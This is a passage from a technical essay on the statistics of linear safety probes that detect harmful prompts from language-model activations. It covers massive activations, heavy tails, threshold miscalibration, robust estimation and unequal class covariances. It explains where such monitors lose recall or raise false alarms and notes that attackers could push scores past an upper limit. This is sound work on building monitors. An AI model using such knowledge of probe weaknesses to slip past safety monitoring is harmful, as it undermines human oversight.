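The two results are compatible. A Laplace distribution would pass the criterion that Haider and colleagues used, but it would usually fail an ordinary normality test on a sample of more than about 500 values. Singh also did not separate the text into classes, so some layers may have failed because their activations differ between kinds of text. The distribution for layer 23, which Singh plots as an example of a failure, has two humps.

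How the tails change with depth is unclear. Haider and colleagues found that kurtosis fell towards 3 in the later layers of GPT-2, and *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) also reports heavier tails in early layers. But *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) reports high kurtosis throughout models with standard attention, particularly in the deeper layers. A developer would therefore have to check the layer that the probe uses.

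### Massive activations

A few coordinates take values hundreds or thousands of times larger than the rest. Researchers call these values massive activations, although each is a single number, not a vector. *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (Raman, Sharma and Zhang, 2025) measured the largest of these values in five models. These values averaged about −300 in Llama 3.1 8B, −1,211 in Llama 2 13B and −9,057 in Qwen2.5 7B. In each model, they always occurred at the first token and in the same coordinate, whatever the text.

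*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how these values arise. In models like Llama, a feed-forward block multiplies two linear functions of its input, so its output can grow with the square of the input's component along some direction. In one or two early layers, a few output coordinates respond extremely strongly to nearly the same direction. A token whose vector points that way gets huge values in all these coordinates, in almost fixed proportions.

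Later layers add values that are typically a hundred to a thousand times smaller, so the huge values persist until the last layers cancel them. In Qwen3 8B, they appear in the seventh of 36 layers and disappear in the last two. A probe on a middle layer therefore receives them at full size.

*Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that massive activations appear when a single input coordinate is above a threshold or, in some models, below one. Besides the first token, the affected tokens tend to carry little meaning of their own.

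Whether these values reach a probe depends on how it pools tokens. The first token can't receive information from any other token. If every prompt starts with the same marker, the marker's activation is therefore identical for every prompt, and it affects the common pooling rules as follows:

- The last token's activation leaves it out. But if the last token is itself one of the affected tokens in some prompts and not in others, the coordinate has two widely separated clusters of values.
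- An average over tokens includes the constant divided by the prompt's length. In Qwen2.5 7B, −9,057 contributes −181 to the average in a 50-token prompt and −18 in a 500-token prompt. The coordinate then mostly measures length, and its distribution is highly skewed.
- The largest value of each coordinate is unaffected by a huge negative number. A huge positive one makes the coordinate the same for every prompt, and therefore useless.
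- With the highest token score, the marker's score sets a minimum for every text.

Leaving out the first token removes the most extreme values but not all outliers. In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model in the style of GPT-2 and measured kurtosis across the coordinates of each token. It averaged 1,657 for the first token and 352 for the others. Choosing a different layer may not help either. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) examines a 290-million-parameter model in which the same coordinate was the largest outlier in 92% of layers.

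Those kurtosis figures describe the numbers within one activation, whereas the Gaussian assumption concerns how activations vary across texts. A coordinate that equals 300 for every text is an extreme outlier by this measure, but it has no effect on the discriminant because it doesn't vary. Kaul and colleagues trace the outliers to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which adjusts the step size for each parameter separately. In a smaller model whose attention and normalization they had already modified, they replaced Adam with a version that works in randomly rotated axes. This reduced the kurtosis from 140 to 3.0, and the model predicted text about as well.

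The effect of outlier coordinates on a probe depends on how much they vary between texts. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) measured the variance in activations for individual words. In GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 1.5B, where the largest values reached about 8,000, one or two directions accounted for between 50% and 90% of the variance in the middle layers. In Llama-3-8B and OLMo 2 7B, where the largest values were only 30 to 40, it took hundreds of directions to account for as much.

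The difference probably arises because Llama models put a marker before the text, while GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 don't. The massive values fall on that marker in Llama, but in the other two models they fall on the first word, which is sometimes the word under study.

### The whole vector

If a Gaussian vector has many coordinates, its Mahalanobis distance from the mean is nearly always about the same. With d coordinates, the squared distance follows a chi-square distribution with mean d and standard deviation √(2d). If activations with 4,096 coordinates were Gaussian, almost all of them would therefore be at a distance of 64 from the mean, give or take 2.

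This can fail badly even if each coordinate looks close to Gaussian. Suppose activations are Gaussian except that half of the vectors are 20% longer than normal and half are 20% shorter. Each coordinate then has a kurtosis of 3.44, which is typical of the Llama measurements above. But the distances cluster around 50 and 75, more than 15 standard deviations from the value expected for a Gaussian. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) found heavy-tailed vector lengths in some image classifiers.

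One way to check for this is to plot the sorted squared distances against the quantiles of the chi-square distribution. *Semantic Volume* (2025) did so for text embeddings, after reducing them to fewer dimensions. It counts a plot as highly Gaussian if a straight line explains at least 80% of the variation, which was true for 90.5% of the queries and 71.4% of the responses. That threshold is lenient, because sorted values always rise together. In an ordinary QQ plot against a Gaussian, an exponential distribution scores about 82%, though it is clearly skewed.

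Mardia's 1970 test uses the average fourth power of the Mahalanobis distance. For a Gaussian in d dimensions, this average is d(d + 2). *Hierarchical Kernel Transformer* (2026) reduces its data to ten dimensions before applying the test, so the Gaussian value is 120.

Some such reduction is necessary for language-model activations. The covariance used to compute the distances is estimated from the same examples, so outliers inflate the variance in their own direction and look closer to the mean than they are. With 5,000 examples of 4,096 coordinates, the squared distances must average about 4,095 and none can exceed 4,998, whatever the distribution, so heavy tails could hardly show up.

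With plenty of data, Mardia's test rejects normality even when the departures from it are too small to matter in practice. *Two-Way Is Better Than One* (2026) avoids the test for this reason and instead draws fitted Gaussian ellipses over a two-dimensional t-SNE map of image features. But t-SNE is designed to keep neighbours together and distorts larger distances, so a neat ellipse on the map is weak evidence that the original vectors are Gaussian.

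There is very little evidence about the joint distribution of residual-stream activations. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained networks with up to 3.3 billion parameters to generate realistic activations, excluding those for the marker at the start of each text. Their main measure of realism, the Fréchet distance, compares only means and covariances, so samples from a Gaussian with the right mean and covariance would get a nearly perfect score. The size of the networks therefore doesn't show that a Gaussian would be inadequate.

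### Why scores can be Gaussian when activations are not

A probe's score is a weighted sum of thousands of coordinates, and such sums are often close to Gaussian even if the vectors are not. Persi Diaconis and David Freedman proved a general version of this in 1984, showing that under fairly mild conditions, most projections of a high-dimensional dataset are close to Gaussian.

A random direction w can be drawn by taking each of its d weights from a bell curve with variance 1/d. For any fixed activation x, measured from the mean, the score w·x then follows a bell curve with variance |x|²/d, where |x| is the length of x. If all activations have about the same length, their scores have about the same variance. If the activations are also nearly at right angles to each other, their scores are nearly independent, so the scores of many activations along a single w look like repeated draws from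 one bell curve.

Devoto and colleagues reported results that fit this argument. They also plotted the model's queries, which attention heads use to look up earlier tokens. Each number in a query is essentially a weighted sum of an activation's coordinates. The queries were clearly bell-shaped, even though the activations had some heavy-tailed outliers.

If the lengths vary, the scores are a mixture of wide and narrow bell curves, which has heavy tails. In the example with lengths 20% above and below normal, the scores have a kurtosis of 3.44 in every direction, and adding up more coordinates doesn't reduce it.

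One dominant coordinate can also keep a probe's score from being approximately Gaussian. Suppose 4,095 independent coordinates have a standard deviation of 1 and one has a standard deviation of 100, with the same gap between the class means in each. The large coordinate accounts for 71% of the variance of a mean-difference probe's score, so the score's distribution largely takes on that coordinate's shape, even if it isn't Gaussian. The linear discriminant divides each gap by its coordinate's variance, which reduces the large coordinate's share of the score's variance to almost zero. Correcting for covariance can therefore make scores more Gaussian, if the covariance is estimated well enough.

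A mixture of topics is harder to avoid. The theorem covers most directions, but a probe's direction is chosen to separate certain texts from others, and it may also separate topics. For example, 95% of safe prompts might be everyday requests whose scores follow a standard normal distribution, and the other 5% might be chemistry questions whose scores are 2.5 higher on average. The combined distribution would look nearly normal, with a kurtosis of 3.8 and a Kolmogorov-Smirnov gap of only 0.03, but chemistry questions would make up 92% of the safe prompts that score above 3.

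No published study seems to have tested whether a safety probe's scores are Gaussian within each class, safe and unsafe. *Steer-to-Detect* (2026) comes fairly close, but its classes are human-written and model-written text. It scales the activations of three models to length 1 and projects them onto the mean direction of their class. The projections have a single peak within each class, but many single-peaked distributions are far from Gaussian, and this direction is not the one that best separates the classes.

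Llorente-Saguer's recall figures came close to what two bell curves of equal width would give. This is encouraging but indirect evidence for the Gaussian model, because different departures from it can cancel out in such a comparison, as can differences between the twelve language models.

Anyone who has the scores could test directly whether they are Gaussian, using a QQ plot for each class. Llorente-Saguer's 750 harmless prompts would be enough to estimate the kurtosis with a standard error of about 0.18 if the scores were Gaussian. But very few of those prompts lie above the 1% threshold, so the plot would be least reliable in the upper tail, which determines the false alarms.

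## What do heavy tails do to the direction and the threshold?

When activations have heavy tails, the direction of a linear discriminant can still be optimal, but a threshold calculated by assuming a Gaussian distribution can produce several times as many false alarms as intended. Extreme values also distort the estimated means and covariance, which can ruin the estimated direction even when the true means and covariance would give the optimal one.

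### Why the best direction can survive

The theory concerns elliptical distributions, whose density depends on x only through D², the squared Mahalanobis distance between x and the mean. The Gaussian and the Student-t are both elliptical. The Student-t is bell-shaped, with tails that depend on a parameter ν, the degrees of freedom. The tails are very heavy at ν = 3, and the distribution approaches a Gaussian as ν grows.

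Suppose that both classes have the same matrix Σ, and that their densities fall in the same way with distance from the mean. An activation is then more likely under the class whose mean is closer in Mahalanobis distance. With equal base rates, the best classifier of any shape simply picks the closer mean. The quadratic terms in D₀² and D₁² cancel, as they did for Gaussians, so the boundary is flat and the best direction is still Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀). Lu and Feng (2025), in *Robust Sparse Precision Matrix Estimation and its Applications*, credit this result to a 1990 paper by Fang and Anderson. They also give the error rate of any linear rule with its threshold halfway between the mean scores:

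error rate = Ψ(−w·(μ₁ − μ₀) / (2√(wᵀΣw)))

Ψ(z) is the share of the standardized distribution that lies below z, as Φ(z) was for Gaussians. Apart from its sign, the fraction is half the square root of Fisher's criterion J, so the direction that maximizes J gives the fewest errors, however heavy the tails are.

Heavy tails can reduce the error rate. At a separation of 2, the error rate is 15.9% for Gaussian classes and 9.1% for Student-t classes with ν = 3 and the same covariance. A few extreme values account for much of the Student-t's variance, so the other values lie closer to the mean.

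This result assumes an elliptical distribution, whose tails are equally heavy in every direction. It doesn't cover massive activations, which affect only a few coordinates. In the earlier example with glitches of ±100 in one coordinate, Fisher's direction misclassified 16% of items, while a better rule misclassified only 0.5%.

### How much a distant activation proves

If one class is rarer than the other, the best boundary is generally curved. Zabolotnii (2026), in *Closed-form fractional radial links for elliptical Mahalanobis discriminant analysis*, works with the exact log-odds, which for a shared Σ are

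φ(D₁²) − φ(D₀²) + ln(π₁/π₀)

where φ(D²) is the logarithm of the density at that distance. For a Gaussian, φ(D²) is −D²/2 plus a constant, which leads to the usual linear score. For a Student-t in d dimensions, the log-odds are

½(ν + d) ln((ν + D₀²)/(ν + D₁²)) + ln(π₁/π₀)

Far from both means, the ratio of D₀² to D₁² is close to 1, so the first term is close to zero and only the base rate is left. A very distant activation is therefore almost no evidence for either class. Under the linear discriminant, the log-odds instead grow in magnitude without limit as the activation moves away from the decision boundary.

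For example, suppose a single score with ν = 3 is centred on 0 for safe items and on 3 for unsafe ones, with a variance of 3 in each class, and one item in ten is unsafe. A discriminant that uses the true means and variance gives log-odds of x − 1.5 − ln 9 for a score of x.

| Score x | True probability of unsafe | Discriminant's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 64% | 33% |
| 4.5 | 69% | 69% |
| 6 | 54% | 91% |
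| 10 | 30% | 99.8% |
| 100 | 11% | almost exactly 100% |

The best rule flags only scores between 2.56 and 6.44, and its error rate is 7.1%. The discriminant flags everything above 3.70 and has an error rate of 8.9%, not much better than the 10% from never flagging anything. Most of its excess error comes from setting the threshold too high, since flagging every score above 2.56 lowers the error rate to 7.2%. A developer can therefore keep a single threshold and lower it. Adding an upper limit would be a bad idea anyway, because attackers could try to push their scores above it.

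Zabolotnii proves that, in two or more dimensions and for smooth densities, only Gaussians have log-odds that are a weighted sum of the two squared distances plus a constant. With a shared Σ, this means that no rescaling of the linear score gives correct probabilities for other elliptical classes. The linear rule with its usual log term is optimal only for Gaussians or equal base rates, not for the whole elliptical family as Feng states.

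In high dimensions the correction has a simple form. Let s be the log-odds that a Gaussian model with the same Σ would give at equal base rates, so that D₀² − D₁² = 2s. If s is small compared with D₁², the first term of the Student-t log-odds is approximately

s(ν + d)/(ν + D₁²)

Two activations can have the same s even though one is twice as far from the mean. If the closer one has log-odds of 4 at equal base rates (a 98% probability of being unsafe), the farther one has log-odds of about 1 (73%). If only 1% of items are unsafe, the best rule flags the closer one only when its equal-base-rate log-odds reach 4.6, and the farther one needs an s about four times as high. A probe with a fixed threshold will therefore get a disproportionate share of its false alarms from distant activations. *Geometric sensitivity of random matrix results* (2011) also finds a rule similar to the linear discriminant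 reasonable for high-dimensional elliptical data, but warns that its approximations are less reliable when the tails are very heavy.

One response to heavy tails is to treat distant inputs separately. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a safety classifier that measures an input's Mahalanobis distance to both the safe and the unsafe mean, using a shared covariance. The classifier marks the input as unfamiliar if both distances exceed a single threshold.

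### False alarms above the target

At a given cut-off, the false-positive rate depends only on the safe scores. We scale these scores to have mean 0 and variance 1, and set the cut-off where a Gaussian would give the intended rate. The table shows how the false-positive rate changes if the scores actually follow a Student-t distribution. The last column gives the cut-off that would guarantee the intended rate for any distribution with this mean and variance.

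| Intended false-positive rate | Gaussian cut-off | Actual rate, ν = 10 | Actual rate, ν = 3 | Guaranteed cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.64 | 4.8% | 3.3% | 4.4 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 1.3% | 1.4% | 9.9 |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 0.31% | 0.64% | 31.6 |
| 0.01% | 3.72 | 0.10% | 0.38% | 100 |

When the target false-alarm rate is 5%, the Gaussian cut-off is slightly too high, and at 1% it is a little too low. If ν = 3, it gives over six times the intended number of false alarms at a target of 0.1%, and nearly forty times at 0.01%. A developer who checked the probe only at 5% or 1% would see little wrong with it.

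If the whole activation vector follows a multivariate Student-t, adding up thousands of coordinates doesn't make the tails lighter, because, as Lu and Feng note, a weighted sum of the coordinates is again a Student-t with the same ν. But three degrees of freedom may be too pessimistic for language models. The ν = 10 column is closer to the measurements, since a Student-t with ν = 10 has a kurtosis of 4, about the highest average that Haider and colleagues found for Llama's coordinates. They measured single coordinates, though, and a probe's scores could have heavier or lighter tails.

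Correcting the threshold can greatly reduce recall. With ν = 3, a true false-positive rate of 0.1% requires a threshold of 5.9 standard deviations. If the unsafe scores have the same distribution shifted up by 3 standard deviations, recall at that threshold is 0.8%, against 46% for Gaussian scores with the same separation and false-positive rate. At a false-positive rate of 1%, recall is almost the same, at 72% for the heavy-tailed scores and 75% for the Gaussian ones.

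The last column of the table comes from Cantelli's inequality. The share of scores at least k standard deviations above the mean is at most 1/(1 + k²), so guaranteeing that no more than 1% of safe scores reach the cut-off requires k = √99, or about 9.95. The worst case is a distribution with 1% of its scores 9.95 standard deviations above the mean and the rest 0.1 below it, and one unusual kind of safe prompt could produce something similar. If the developer also knows that the distribution has a single peak, a sharper inequality lowers the cut-off to about 6.6. Both cut-offs are far too high for a probe with a separation of 3, so knowing the variance of the safe scores is not enough to set a useful threshold.

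### What one outlier does to the estimates

The discussion so far has used the true means and Σ. A developer has to estimate them, and a single extreme value can have a large effect on the estimates.

Suppose two independent coordinates each have variance 1, with mean (0, 0) for safe items and (2, 2) for unsafe ones. The training set has 20 examples of each class, and their sample means and covariances exactly match these values. Now add 40 to the second coordinate of one unsafe example that was at the class mean. This could happen if one prompt ended in a token with a massive activation.

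The estimated unsafe mean moves to (2, 4). The variance of the second coordinate in the unsafe class rises from 1 to 77, so the pooled variance is 39. The table gives error rates on new, uncontaminated data, with each threshold halfway between the estimated means.

| Probe | Direction w | Safe items flagged | Unsafe items missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminant, no outlier | (2, 2) | 7.9% | 7.9% |
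| Mean difference, with outlier | (2, 4) | 1.3% | 32.7% |
| Discriminant, with outlier | (2, 0.10) | 13.5% | 15.9% |
| Discriminant, outlier clipped | (2, 1.41) | 7.1% | 9.3% |

The mean difference gives the contaminated coordinate too much weight, and its threshold is much too high. The discriminant nearly ignores that coordinate, which protects its threshold but discards half of the useful information. The last row shows the effect of clipping, which caps the second coordinate at 5 standard deviations above its correct mean.

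Under heavy tails, more data helps only slowly. For most distributions, halving the typical error in an estimated variance takes four times as many examples. For a Student-t with ν = 3, it takes about eight times as many, because the fourth power of the values has no finite average. *A Direct Estimation Approach to Sparse Linear Discriminant Analysis* (2011) proves that one type of discriminant still approaches the lowest possible error rate under some heavy tails. The proof doesn't cover ν = 3, because it requires a power higher than the fourth to have a finite average. Under the heavy tails it does cover, the number of coordinates may grow only as a power of the number of examples, whereas under light tails it may grow exponentially.

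Lu and Feng's simulations show how large this problem can be. They trained discriminants on 200 examples with 120 coordinates, using either ordinary estimates or robust ones that limit the influence of each example. On Gaussian data, the average of the two classes' error rates was 18% with the ordinary estimates and 20% with the robust ones. On Student-t data with ν = 3 and the same covariance, it was 32% and 24%. The true direction should make fewer errors on the heavy-tailed data than on the Gaussian data, so the whole deterioration comes from estimation. (The stated gap between the means, 0.05 in each of ten coordinates, would make an error rate of about 44% unavoidable for Gaussian classes. It's presumably a misprint for 0.5.)

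The damage is much smaller with moderate tails and plenty of data. In *Compressing Large Sample Data for Discriminant Analysis* (2020), the data have 100 coordinates and each class follows a Student-t distribution with ν = 5. A discriminant fitted to a random subsample of 2,000 examples had an error rate of 3.32%, compared with 3.06% for one fitted to all 10,000 examples after compressing them into 2,000. Some of that difference may be because the subsample contains less information.

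### Normalizing length in image models

The best-known fix for heavy tails is to divide each vector by its length before fitting the model. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein tested this on 44 image classifiers, where the task was to detect images unlike anything in the training data. Like the discriminant, the standard detector fits a Gaussian model with one mean per class and one covariance shared by all classes, but it has 1,000 classes. It rejects an image that is far from every mean.

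In the SwinV2-B classifier, the lengths of the vectors varied far more than they would in samples from the fitted Gaussians. QQ plots along three directions showed much heavier tails than a Gaussian has. The detector scored long vectors as unfamiliar and short ones as familiar, almost regardless of what the images showed. It therefore often accepted plain black or other single-colour images, which tend to produce short vectors.

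Normalizing the length moved the QQ plots closer to a straight line and made the classes' variances more alike. Müller and Hein measured the share of unfamiliar images that the detector wrongly accepted when its cut-off accepted 95% of familiar ones. Averaged over five datasets, the results were:

| Image classifier | Original vectors | Normalized vectors |
|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | 41.6% | 26.7% |
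| DeiT3-B | 39.8% | 32.5% |
| ResNet-50, contrastive training | 95.5% | 44.5% |
| ViT-B, "augreg" training | 25.7% | 28.3% |
| Average of all 44 | 42.5% | 34.9% |

Normalization helped in 41 of the 44 models. Two of the three exceptions were trained with "augreg", a particular mix of data augmentation and regularization, and their vector lengths were already roughly consistent with a Gaussian. This supports the idea that normalization works by correcting heavy-tailed lengths. On 17 tests with artificial noise images, the original detector failed 5, 10 and 14 times in three models, while the normalized one never failed.

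Full normalization isn't always the best choice. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) tests normalization with adjustable strength, which changes the lengths of the feature vectors but keeps their directions. Choosing the strength using only in-distribution images worked better than fixed normalization in most settings.

### Would it help a safety probe?

In theory, measuring each score from the safe mean and dividing it by the activation's Mahalanobis distance from that mean could greatly improve recall. A multivariate Student-t vector is its class mean plus R times a Gaussian vector, where R varies from text to text. With thousands of coordinates, R can be estimated almost exactly from the distance, so dividing by the distance makes the safe scores follow a bell curve again. For ν = 3 and a separation of 3, recall at a false-positive rate of 0.1% rises from 0.8% to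 about 76%. This exceeds the 46% for Gaussian classes because many texts have a small R and are easy to classify once R is known. The resulting rule is not linear in the activation.

That calculation is a best case. Ordinary normalization divides by the length of the activation without first subtracting a mean, so it removes R completely only if R also scales the mean. It also can't remove heavy tails that come from a mixture of topics.

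The improvements in *Mahalanobis++* may not fully carry over to a two-class discriminant either. That detector measures distance from a mean, which depends directly on a vector's length. The discriminant uses the difference between two squared distances, D₀² − D₁², in which the squared length cancels. Variation in length then only changes the scale of the scores, so longer vectors get more extreme scores in both directions.

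The best evidence from language models comes from Mohammad and Bayazıt, who tested their detector HERALD with and without normalization. Scaling each layer's direction to length 1 raised the average F1 by 0.5 to 0.8 points on three models. Normalizing the activations as well added another 1.2 to 1.5 points. Scaling a direction can't change how a single layer ranks prompts, so the first gain must come from the small network that combines the layers. Some of the second gain may come from there too. Mohammad and Bayazıt did not report whether normalization made the tails lighter or improved recall at a low false-positive rate, and no other published study seems to have tested this for a discriminant on language-model activations.

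Speaker recognition is an encouraging precedent. Its systems summarized each recording as a vector called an i-vector, and a heavy-tailed model described these vectors better than a Gaussian one but was slow. According to *Gaussian meta-embeddings for efficient scoring of a heavy-tailed PLDA model* (2018), researchers then found that a Gaussian model was just as accurate after length normalization, which took almost no extra computation. In *Fast variational Bayes for heavy-tailed PLDA applied to i-vectors and x-vectors* (2018), a heavy-tailed model without normalization did slightly better still, but only when it was trained directly to tell speakers apart.

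There is also reason to expect length to matter little in a language model. Models like Llama rescale the residual-stream vector to a standard size before each block processes it, so the blocks respond mainly to its direction. The detector in *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026) measures only the angle between a prompt's activation and the main direction of variation among safe prompts.

The length of an activation vector can still carry information about safety. *CLASP* (2026) deals with text that attackers write to corrupt the internal state of Mamba, a non-transformer language model. Tokens in this text cause sharp spikes in the length of the vectors Mamba's blocks produce. Normalization would erase that signal unless the developer kept the length as a separate input.

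Massive activations also distort normalized vectors. In the earlier example of Qwen2.5 7B, the first token's outlier adds −181 to the average activation at 50 tokens and −18 at 500. If the other coordinates have a combined length of 50 in both prompts, the whole vector's length is about 188 in the short prompt and 53 in the long one. Normalizing then makes the other coordinates 3.5 times smaller in the short prompt, even though they were identical before. A developer should therefore leave out the first token or cap the outlier coordinate before normalizing.

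### Other repairs

Clipping limits each coordinate to a fixed range, such as 5 standard deviations either side of its median. It works well against isolated outliers, as in the example with 20 examples per class, but does little about vectors that are long because all their coordinates are scaled up. If an activation is twice as far from the mean as usual and its coordinates are otherwise Gaussian, only about 1% of its coordinates exceed the limit.

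Clipping activations has had mixed results in image models. ReAct, as described by Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, clips activations above a single threshold shared by all coordinates. In Müller and Hein's tests, adding ReAct to a detector that uses the classifier's outputs reduced the share of wrongly accepted images from 53% to 51% on average. The share fell from 36% to 31% on SwinV2-B but rose from 83% to almost 100% on ResNet-101, so the effect of clipping should be checked on each model.

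Robust estimates change how the developer calculates the means and covariance, without changing the activations. Lu and Feng replace each mean with the spatial median, the point with the smallest total distance to the examples. They subtract this median from each example, scale the result to length 1, and calculate the covariance from these unit vectors. An example 40 standard deviations away therefore counts no more than any other. In a test on 100 gene measurements from kidney tissue, with a tenth of the values replaced by extreme ones, this reduced the average error rate from 18% to 15% for one type of discriminant and from 18% to 16% for another.

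The covariance of unit vectors is distorted if a few directions dominate the variance. Lu and Feng's proof that the distortion vanishes in high dimensions assumes that no direction has a disproportionate variance, and language-model activations often violate this assumption. If one direction has half of the total variance and the rest is spread evenly over thousands of others, that direction's share falls to about 34% in the unit vectors. The discriminant then gives it almost twice the weight it should. Feng lists older robust methods, such as the minimum covariance determinant, which is based on the most compact subset of the examples. That method needs more examples than coordinates, which rules it out for many safety probes.

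Shrinkage does not replace robust estimation. *TrajGuard* (2026) describes a jailbreak detector that reduces the number of dimensions, fits a Gaussian to each class, and uses shrinkage to stabilize the covariances. Shrinkage reduces the noise from a small sample, but an outlier still shifts the estimated means just as much.

A developer could also model the tails explicitly. Zabolotnii estimates the function φ from the data instead of assuming it is Gaussian, and tested this method on six financial series. It did better than a Gaussian classifier with a separate covariance for each class on the three series with the heaviest tails, and equally well on the other three. Nobody seems to have tried it on a language model.

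The simplest way to correct the threshold is to set it using held-out data. For a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a developer runs the probe on safe texts that weren't used in training and sets the threshold at the score that 0.1% of them exceed. With enough texts, this works for any distribution of scores, as long as live traffic resembles those texts. It can't restore the recall lost to heavy tails, so clipping, normalization and robust estimation are still worth trying. These all change the scores, so the developer has to set the threshold after applying them.

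## What if safe and unsafe activations have different covariances?

If safe and unsafe activations are both Gaussian but have different covariances, the best boundary between them is curved. A linear discriminant can't match that shape, and its direction and threshold are often wrong too. The covariances probably differ, but probes with curved boundaries have so far detected harmful prompts only slightly better than linear probes, and sometimes worse.

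### The terms that no longer cancel

Zhu and Khalili (2026), in *WAQS*, write out the log-odds for two Gaussian classes with separate covariances, Σ₁ for unsafe activations and Σ₀ for safe ones:

−½xᵀ(Σ₁⁻¹ − Σ₀⁻¹)x + (Σ₁⁻¹μ₁ − Σ₀⁻¹μ₀)·x + c

The constant c contains the base rates and the term ½ln(|Σ₀|/|Σ₁|). Flagging x whenever this expression is positive gives the quadratic discriminant, or QDA.

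If the covariances were equal, the first term and the determinants would cancel. Here they remain, and the first term makes the boundary curved. The second term scales each mean by its own class's covariance, so its direction generally differs from that of the linear discriminant. The determinants count against the more spread-out class because its density is lower near its mean.

### A wrong threshold and a wrong shape

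Suppose a Gaussian measurement x has mean 0 and variance 1 for safe items, and mean 2 and variance 9 for unsafe ones. If both classes are equally common, the log-odds that an item is unsafe are (4x² + 2x − 2)/9 − ln 3, which is positive when x is above 1.49 or below −1.99. Gyamfi and colleagues give a general formula for the two cut-offs. The linear discriminant averages the two variances and puts its threshold halfway between the means, at 1.

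| Rule | Safe items flagged | Unsafe items missed | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag above 1 (linear discriminant) | 15.9% | 36.9% | 26.4% |
| Flag above 1.49 (best single cut-off) | 6.8% | 43.3% | 25.0% |
| Flag above 1.49 or below −1.99 (QDA) | 9.1% | 34.1% | 21.6% |

The linear discriminant's error rate is 4.8 percentage points above the lowest possible. Moving the threshold removes 1.4 of these points, but removing the other 3.4 requires a second threshold.

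Correcting the threshold is easy because it takes only the mean and variance of the scores in each class. The gain from the second cut-off is less dependable. QDA flags scores far out on the safe side because extreme scores in either direction are more common in the unsafe class, which has the wider spread. If real safe traffic is more varied than the training examples, many of those extreme scores will come from unusual but harmless requests.

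The linear discriminant's predicted error rate, Φ(−Δ/2), is also wrong, at 32.7% compared with the actual 26.4%. But the predicted AUROC of 0.74 is exactly right, because AUROC depends on the two variances only through their sum.

For the same reason, AUROC doesn't show which class has the larger variance, which matters a great deal when false alarms have to be rare. In this example, a single cut-off with a false-positive rate of 1% has a recall of 46%. Recall would be 8% if both variances were 5, and practically zero if the safe class had variance 9 and the unsafe class variance 1, although neither change would alter the AUROC.

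Different covariances may help explain why ShieldGemma's recall in Llorente-Saguer's tests was 15 points lower than its AUROC would imply if the safe and unsafe scores followed equally wide bell curves. Bell curves would match both figures if the standard deviation of the safe scores were about 1.3 times that of the unsafe scores. Heavy tails in the safe scores could have the same effect.

### The best linear direction

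Fisher's criterion J is still defined when the covariances differ, because it needs only the gap between the mean scores and a within-class variance, which can be computed from the average of the two covariances. Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, describe Fisher's method as making no equal-covariance assumption. That is true of the calculation, but the resulting direction may not give the fewest errors. If both classes are Gaussian, it does maximize AUROC, because the AUROC of a score w·x is Φ(√(J/2)), which increases with J whatever the two covariances are.

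Anderson and Bahadur worked out the linear rule with the fewest errors in 1962. As Gyamfi and colleagues present it, its direction has the form

w = [sΣ₀ + (1 − s)Σ₁]⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

and its threshold is w·μ₀ + s·wᵀΣ₀w. The number s sets how much weight each class's covariance gets, and s = ½ gives the linear discriminant's direction. At the best s, the two classes' score distributions, each multiplied by its base rate, cross at the threshold. But the widths of those distributions depend on w, and w depends on s, which is why a developer has to search for the best direction.

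An example with two uncorrelated coordinates shows how much the direction can matter. The class means differ by 3 in each coordinate. Safe items have variances of 1 and 9, and unsafe items have variances of 9 and 1. The average variance is 5 in both coordinates, so the linear discriminant weights them equally.

| Direction | s | AUROC | Error rate, equal base rates | Recall at a 1% false-positive rate |
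|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), linear discriminant | 0.50 | 0.91 | 17.1% | 33% |
| (3, 1), fewest errors | 0.81 | 0.88 | 16.6% | 59% |
| (6, 1), highest recall | 0.95 | 0.86 | 16.9% | 62% |

The linear discriminant is 27 degrees away from the direction with the fewest errors, but its error rate is only half a percentage point higher. But at a false-positive rate of 1%, its recall is little more than half that of the best direction. At that rate, the spread of the safe scores determines the threshold, so the best direction relies mostly on the first coordinate, where safe items vary least. The direction (1, 3) has the same error rate as (3, 1) at equal base rates, but its recall at the 1% false-positive rate is only 2%. A developer who can tolerate few false alarms should therefore try giving the safe covariance more weight than the usual average does.

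Gyamfi and colleagues point out that s can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1 when one class is much rarer than the other. If harm is rare enough, the best threshold lies above the mean score of the unsafe items. The probe then catches only the upper part of the unsafe distribution, so it catches more unsafe items when that distribution is wider, and Σ₁ gets a negative weight.

Gyamfi and colleagues wrote an algorithm that searches for the best linear rule. On two simulated Gaussian datasets, it raised accuracy from the linear discriminant's 76.0% to 78.7% and from 76.9% to 78.4%. It also did better than the linear discriminant on eight of ten real datasets, though by less than a point on seven of them. Accuracy fell by 4.1 points on liver disorders and 0.5 points on spam, the only real datasets with just two classes. The algorithm minimizes the error rate that Gaussian classes would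 have, which isn't the actual error rate if the classes are not Gaussian. When Gyamfi and colleagues then adjusted the weights to reduce actual mistakes on the training data, accuracy on liver disorders and spam rose above the linear discriminant's.

### Why the covariances probably differ

"Unsafe" covers many kinds of text, such as malware, hate speech and fraud, and "safe" covers almost everything else. Suppose the activations for each kind of text have the same covariance W around their own mean. Each class's covariance is then W plus the covariance of the means of the kinds within it. The two classes have equal covariances only if the means for harmful kinds vary in the same directions, and by the same amounts, as the means for harmless kinds. There is no obvious reason to expect this. In the one-dimensional example, the unsafe variance of 9 could consist of a variance of 1 within each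 kind of harm and 8 between kinds.

It's harder to say which class is wider. Safe traffic covers nearly everything people ask, which suggests that the safe class is wider. But if the safe examples in a training set are all short, simple instructions, the estimated safe covariance will be too small.

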